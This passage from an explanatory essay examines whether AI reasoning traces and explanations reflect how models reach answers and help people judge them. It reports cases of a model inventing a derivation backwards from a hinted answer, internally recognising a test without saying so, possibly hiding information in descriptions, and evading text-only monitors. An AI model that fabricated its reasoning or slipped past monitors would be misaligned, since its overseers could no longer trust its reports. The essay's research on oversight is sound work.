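The stated reasons can still be true when the answer is settled early. A model given a report of the closed bridge may choose the market road immediately and then write an accurate comparison. The apparent deliberation is misleading, though, because an engineer might wrongly infer from three rounds of checking that the decision was close, or that an error in the third round could have changed the route.

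Attribution graphs show more of the process by mapping how a model's internal features, such as one that responds to numbers near 60, influenced each other on the way to an answer. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues describe, an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey used them to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined features that carry out addition with features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead gave the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

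That description came after the answer, so it isn't a reasoning trace in the usual sense. It resembles the explanation a language model gives when a dispatcher asks why it chose a route. Barez and colleagues consider an account with such shortcuts incomplete ("lossy, not false") but still useful if someone validates it.

They judge a second case from the same study more strictly. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead there. Even a careful reader could not reliably detect this from the written steps.

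Graphs take expertise to interpret, so Anthropic has also developed a way to translate internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes a set of internal numbers in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description contains more information about the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its written output didn't mention this. Other methods supported the finding.

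A language model writes these descriptions, and its training doesn't explicitly reward it for making them faithful. The two copies could in principle learn to pass information through words that mean something else to a human reader. In a December statement, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes it as increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

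### Traces that help without meaning what they say

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which developed much of human-aware planning, doubts that traces should count as reasoning. They argue that if training rewards correct final answers, a model will keep producing whatever text makes those answers more likely. That text can lead the model to the right answer without meaning to the model what it means to a reader. Better answers are therefore not evidence that a trace describes how the model found them, and words like "thinking" invite people to trust the trace for the wrong reason.

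*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tests this idea and summarises the group's earlier experiments with mazes. In the maze experiments, the researchers trained new models on mazes together with the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A program can check whether each step in such a trace is one that A\* could have taken. For A\* itself, the trace is a faithful process explanation, because A\* does exactly what the trace records.

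In the trained models, the validity of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the solution. Models trained on swapped traces, in which each maze was paired with the steps for a different one, still solved mazes well. Traces also weren't longer for harder mazes, so their length didn't measure effort. These results held after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of imitation.

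The 2026 study instead used questions about short texts, such as where a man worked while he was employed at a university. A correct trace names the type of question and the fact that answers it, while an incorrect trace gets both wrong but is still followed by the correct answer. The table gives the share of correct answers after training on each kind of example.

| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
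|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Simple stories | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Simple stories | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

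Training on incorrect traces beat training on correct ones in three of the seven rows. The clearest case is Qwen on the simple stories, where after training on incorrect traces it gave the right answer 95% of the time but never named the right facts in its trace. Anyone who judged those traces by the answers would have wrongly trusted them.

The experiment is weaker evidence against traces in general than it first appears. In five of the seven rows, the models did best, or nearly best, with no trace, so they had little need to use one. The traces meant to be incorrect were also sometimes correct. On the questions about dates, the two smaller models named the right fact in 57% and 74% of their traces, despite having trained on wrong ones.

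Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. That figure means little unless we know how often incorrect traces led to correct answers. For the two smaller models trained on incorrect traces, there was no statistically significant link between the correctness of the trace and that of the answer. But we should expect this result, because those models were trained on examples that always paired a wrong trace with a right answer.

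The group also asked 100 people to rate traces, 25 people for each of four types. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1's original traces averaged 3.39 for interpretability. Summaries of them scored between 4.2 and 4.6 on the individual questions, and the short correct traces scored between 4.5 and 4.9. R1's traces were also by far the most tiring to read, averaging 4.59 for mental demand, effort and frustration. Yet three of the four models in this part of the study improved most when trained on R1's traces.

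These ratings are good evidence that designers shouldn't show raw traces to users. They don't measure whether the traces were faithful, since a two-sentence trace is easy to follow whether or not the model used it. In an earlier paper on the same ratings, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) sensibly conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from the traces.

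The implications for frontier models are less clear. The models in the table have between 1 and 8 billion parameters and learned by copying a few thousand short traces in a fixed format. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that these models picked up the format and ignored the content. Frontier models learn largely from the results of their own reasoning, on problems they can't solve just by copying a format. The experiments show that a model can give good answers after meaningless traces, but not how often this happens in a model that developed its traces while learning to solve hard problems.

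The paraphrasing test is directly relevant to the dispute because rewording a trace should make the answers worse if the trace works as a private code that only looks like English. Lanham and colleagues found almost no such effect, though they tested a 2023 model whose traces averaged four sentences. Boppana and colleagues offer an explanation between the two extremes. They suggest that training that rewards answers also favours relevant and mostly true statements, because those help to find the answer, but does not encourage a model to be brief or to indicate when it has settled on an answer. This would explain traces that are sound in content but misleading about the process.

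### When the model can't answer without writing

The case for reading traces is strongest for problems that a model can't solve without writing out intermediate steps. A language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can compute before writing something down. For a longer calculation, it must use the text as working memory, so the intermediate results have to be in the trace, where an overseer can read them. A large group of researchers led by Tomek Korbak made this argument in 2025 in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and called this opportunity for oversight new and fragile.

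Several of the results above fit this argument. Lanham and colleagues found that the model depended most on the trace in algebra, where it did worst without one. Boppana and colleagues found that R1's text kept pace with its internal state on the hard questions. The models METR tested, described in the previous section, almost always showed the steps needed to work out a complex clue.

A company can check whether the argument applies to its own planner. Suppose the model solves 80 of 100 delivery problems when allowed to reason in writing and 5 when it must answer at once. At least 75 of its solutions then needed the trace. If it solves 78 without writing, most of its solutions did not need the trace, so the argument gives no reason to believe the traces are accurate, though they may be. The comparison has to use the company's own problems because Lanham's results varied so much between tasks.

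If a model needs its trace to reach an answer, it must be using the text, but not every sentence necessarily does what it appears to do. Kambhampati's group could accept that a model needs its trace to plan a long route and still deny that the trace is an explanation. Rewording the trace and letting the model continue from it would test this, since only the information carried by the meaning would survive. A necessary trace can also omit an influence that the model can follow without written reasoning, such as a manager's note. Researchers have found settings in which models can evade monitors that read only the text.

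Models also need to write out their reasoning for fewer problems than before. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A delivery problem that required a written calculation last year may not require one now, though the new model may still write a similar trace. A company that relies on traces to oversee its planner would have to repeat the comparison with every new model.

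## Measuring whether explanations help people judge an answer

An accurate explanation of how a plan was made is of little use to a dispatcher who has to approve it unless it helps her tell good plans from bad ones. To test whether an explanation does this, researchers show people right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and count which ones they accept. Many studies only ask people whether they liked an explanation or trusted the system, which is easier but doesn't measure whether the explanation helped them judge the answer.

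### Why satisfaction and stated trust mislead

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science problems, with various kinds of explanation. After each problem, they asked whether the explanation had helped the person understand how R1 reached its answer. Participants rated R1's own reasoning traces helpful least often, 56.5% of the time, and arguments that a different model had written afterwards most often, 83% of the time. That model had seen only the question and the answer and had been told to explain why the answer was correct, so its arguments contained no information about how R1 had reached it.

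People did not judge answers more accurately when they found a trace helpful. They accepted R1's answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 56% of the time with traces they found helpful and 67% of the time with those they found unhelpful. The traces they found unhelpful mostly came with wrong answers, so their distrust was often justified.

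Preferences can be just as misleading. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, including plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller questions. Some solutions contained a planted error. Participants preferred the plan format overall, and most often chose the smaller questions as the best format for critical evaluation.

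| Format | Overall favourite | Flagged an error in a correct solution | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

These differences are uncertain. Each format had only about 25 correct solutions, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two false alarms and five. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for these rates. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could have found errors by comparing them. The study does show that people don't necessarily judge solutions best in a popular format.

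An increase in stated trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study of 68 people, found that expressions of certainty increased people's trust and their confidence in their decisions. But a language model can express certainty even when its answer is wrong.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are two ways to fail.

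| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Two people can have the same share of correct judgments but make different mistakes, because the measure combines accepting bad plans with rejecting good ones. Suppose a planner produces 80 good plans and 20 bad ones. One dispatcher accepts them all, so 80% of her judgments are correct. Another accepts 64 of the good plans and 4 of the bad ones. Her judgments are also 80% correct, but she has rejected 16 bad plans and 16 good ones.

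We therefore need two rates: the share of right answers people accept, *a*, and the share of wrong answers they accept, *w*. The dispatcher who accepts everything has *a* = *w* = 100%. Her colleague has *a* = 80% and *w* = 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points. An explanation that raises both rates equally has only made people more willing to accept answers. If the gap widens, people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

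Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If *p* is the share of all answers that are right, this is

(1 − p)w / (pa + (1 − p)w).

The careful dispatcher's false trust is 4 out of 68, or about 6%. If half the plans were bad and she judged just as well, it would be 20%. False trust therefore depends on the planner's reliability as well as the person's judgment, so we can't compare it between studies with different shares of wrong answers.

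Showing people how confident the system is doesn't necessarily help them judge its answers. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. People still couldn't tell which answers were wrong among those with similar scores.

### Whether explanations make wrong answers more convincing

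*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, is an influential warning. As Palod and colleagues summarise it, explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was right, so both rates, *a* and *w*, rose.

Palod and colleagues tested whether this also happens with explanations from language models. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and the participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject matter but would rarely be able to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

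| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments both make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct, but its figures don't support this for traces. They also don't support the claim that only arguments both for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right from wrong, because the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers people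 accepted was just as wide with traces.

The significance tests compare each condition only with the arguments for and against, so they don't show whether traces work better or worse than the answer alone. Each condition had about 100 judgments of wrong answers. A rough calculation that treats these judgments as independent gives a 95% range for the effect of traces on accepting wrong answers, from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 14. Traces might therefore be considerably more harmful or more helpful than the table suggests.

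*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found no benefit from traces. A language model helped 559 people solve ten logic problems of the kind used in US law school admissions. The model answered five of the ten correctly, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 5.

| Shown to participants | Average score out of 10 | Score they thought they had | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
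|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

People trusted the model more with either kind of trace, but neither kind raised their scores. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable because both groups used GPT-5. It is also precise enough that summaries are unlikely to have raised scores by more than about a quarter of a problem on average.

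The low score with full traces is harder to interpret because it could come from the model, the display or the length of the trace. GPT-5 doesn't show its full traces, so this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which both models scored the same, but people could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and one model may have answered them more helpfully. The full-trace group also had to read the trace before they could press a button to reveal the answer, whereas the summary group saw the summary and the answer together.

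People in all three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. Those who reported planning and monitoring their own thinking more carefully overestimated themselves slightly more. A company therefore can't rely on its dispatchers to report whether explanations have improved their judgment.

Explanations sometimes help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used law school admission problems. People agreed with 89.2% of a language model's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones when they saw its explanations, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the answers. The explanations therefore helped with both right and wrong answers, although people still failed to recover from more than half of the wrong ones. People also rated these explanations highest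 for clarity and trust. But Fernandes and colleagues found higher trust without better performance on similar problems, so we can't tell from ratings whether explanations improved people's performance.

### Arguments for and against

Two-sided explanations produced the most promising result in Palod and colleagues' study. The researchers gave a language model the question and R1's answer, and asked it for reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not, with up to 250 words for each side. They liken this to a reviewer listing a paper's strengths and weaknesses before an editor decides.

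People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw only the answer, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Their judgments were also significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.032), and they accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only arguments in favour (p = 0.017). But Palod and colleagues made 15 such comparisons and report no correction for multiple testing, so either result could be due to chance.

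The arguments against an answer could also be much better. One problem asked for the value of an integral, and R1's answer was right. The arguments against it were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make a sign error. Anyone could make these mistakes on such a problem, and the arguments included no claim that R1 had made them.

The benefit may also depend on how much the reader already knows. Among people who thought they might be able to solve a problem given time, 64% of judgments were correct with both sides and 47% with the answer alone. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, 62% were correct with both sides and 80% with the answer alone. These groups were small, but the pattern is plausible, since a dispatcher who knows the roads, for example, may do better without a list of vague doubts.

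Choosing between a trace and a two-sided explanation also depends on how often the planner is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans are bad and people accept good and bad plans at the rates in Palod and colleagues' table. With two-sided explanations instead of traces, they would accept 0.7 fewer bad plans and reject 6.6 more good ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan does more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This might be true of plans for moving patients, but probably not of plans for delivering office supplies.

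A planning system can give more specific arguments against a plan than a language model can give against an answer to a science problem. For the route over the bridge, it could give the dispatcher three objections she can check: the plan fails if the bridge closes before ten o'clock, the system's information about the bridge is from last night, and the market route would cost 3 more.

### Why checkable explanations may work better

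An explanation is evidence for a plan only if it would be less likely to accompany a bad plan. In terms of odds,

odds that the plan is good after the explanation = odds before × (chance of seeing it with a good plan / chance of seeing it with a bad plan).

Suppose 80% of a planner's plans are good, and a language model can write a convincing argument for 95% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones. A convincing argument should then raise the dispatcher's confidence in a plan only from 80% to 81%. Suppose instead that the explanation lists the facts the plan depends on, and she checks them against current road reports. If 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones pass this check, a pass should raise her confidence from 80% to 95%.

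In *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps people only when it makes an answer easier to verify. People will also check the answer only if doing so takes little enough effort.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students worked solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. The students could check every step themselves. The three interactive formats highlighted the quantities in colour and kept a summary of the problem beside the solution.

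| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines resembling program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The three didn't differ significantly from each other in overall judgments, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

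The figures for correct judgments have a serious weakness because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. With so few correct solutions, the study can hardly show whether the graph made people too suspicious. Students' success at finding the wrong step is better evidence, because general suspicion wouldn't help them find it. The paper also seems to misreport its statistics, since it gives the same overall test result for judgments, wrong steps and time.

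Other features can help people notice that an answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people answer factual questions with ChatGPT. The participants treated contradictions in an explanation as a warning sign and looked up sources to check details. The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations in that experiment increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and contradictions reduced reliance on wrong ones.

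Good presentation can also make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research finding that highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but made wrong ones more convincing.

Whether participants could check the answers would explain some of the differences between these studies. Zhou and colleagues' students could verify each step and often found the error, while Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't verify. But this doesn't account for why explanations helped with law school problems in one study and not in another. None of these studies varied how easy the same task was to verify while keeping everything else fixed. Fernandes and colleagues propose such an experiment,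 in which participants could see the correct answer with one click for some questions but couldn't look it up for others.

Checkable explanations also have limits. In the oxygen cylinder example, checking every stated fact would not have revealed the missing rule. A validator can't compare the planning model with the request and the world, so making that comparison is the best use of people's limited attention.

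### A protocol for testing a planning system

The search-and-rescue study of model reconciliation had no group without explanations and no plans that would fail. The following example, with illustrative numbers, shows how a test of a delivery planner could include both.

1. **Prepare pairs of plans.** Testers take 30 real delivery requests and make a good plan and a bad plan for each, identical apart from one fault. In a third of the bad plans, the planning model contains an outdated fact, such as a closed bridge listed as open. In another third, it lacks a rule from the request. The rest are needlessly expensive. Testers discard any plan that the validator rejects, because dispatchers would never see it.
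2. **Let the system explain all of them.** It must explain the bad plans in the same way as the good ones. If testers wrote these explanations, the results would depend on the testers' writing.
3. **Divide people at random into three groups.** One sees only the plan, and another sees the plan with the system's explanation. The third sees the plan with a text of the same length that praises it but contains nothing to check. This shows how much of any effect comes from merely having an explanation, since even empty justifications can influence trust. Everyone has the original request and the current road reports.
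4. **Collect the judgments.** Each person reviews 20 good plans and 10 bad ones in random order, and never sees both plans from a pair. Nobody knows how many are bad. People accept or reject each plan, name the fault if they reject it, and give their confidence from 0 to 100. They earn a bonus for each correct judgment.
5. **Compare the groups.** The main measures are the shares of bad and good plans accepted. The others are the share of faults that people named correctly, the time taken, and whether people were more confident when they were right. Testers ask about satisfaction and trust at the end, but don't use the answers to decide whether the system passes.

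A third of the plans are bad, probably far more than in real use. With a realistic share, such as one in a hundred, each person would have to review hundreds of plans to see a few bad ones. The company can use the two acceptance rates to estimate results at its planner's real error rate, though people may become less watchful when bad plans are rare.

The number of people depends on how large an effect the company wants to detect. Suppose dispatchers accept 50% of bad plans without an explanation, and the company wants to know whether explanations reduce this to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

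7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments of bad plans, where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. This comes to 167. But one person's judgments tend to resemble each other, because some people are more trusting than others. To allow for this, testers multiply by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of bad plans per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each group needs 467 judgments, or 47 people. Showing each person 20 bad plans would reduce this only to 40 people. A small trial run can provide a better estimate of ρ.

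By the same formula, detecting a fall from 54% to 47% would take about 800 independent judgments per group. A fall of that size is roughly the difference between traces and two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' study, which had about 100 per group.

Before the test, the company should also decide how large a drop in the acceptance of good plans it would tolerate. Under the same assumptions, if dispatchers normally accept 90% of good plans, 27 people per group are enough to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points, and 107 per group are enough to rule out a drop of more than 5. The table shows how to interpret the results relative to the group that sees only the plans.

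| Bad plans accepted | Good plans accepted | Likely effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | As many or more | It helps people judge plans |
| As many | More | It helps people recognise good plans but not catch bad ones |
| More | More | It mainly persuades |
| Fewer | Fewer | It makes people more cautious, and is worthwhile only if bad plans are costly enough |

To pass, the system's explanations should produce the result in the first row, and people who see them should accept fewer bad plans than people who see the empty praise.

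A company with only a dozen dispatchers can't fill three groups. It could instead have each dispatcher review half the plans with explanations and half without, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Half the dispatchers should start without explanations, because what people learn from explanations may help them judge later plans. With a dozen people, the study could still detect only a large effect.

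The company should repeat the test after dispatchers have used the planner for several months. By then they may have stopped checking the facts in the explanations, especially if the planner has usually been right.
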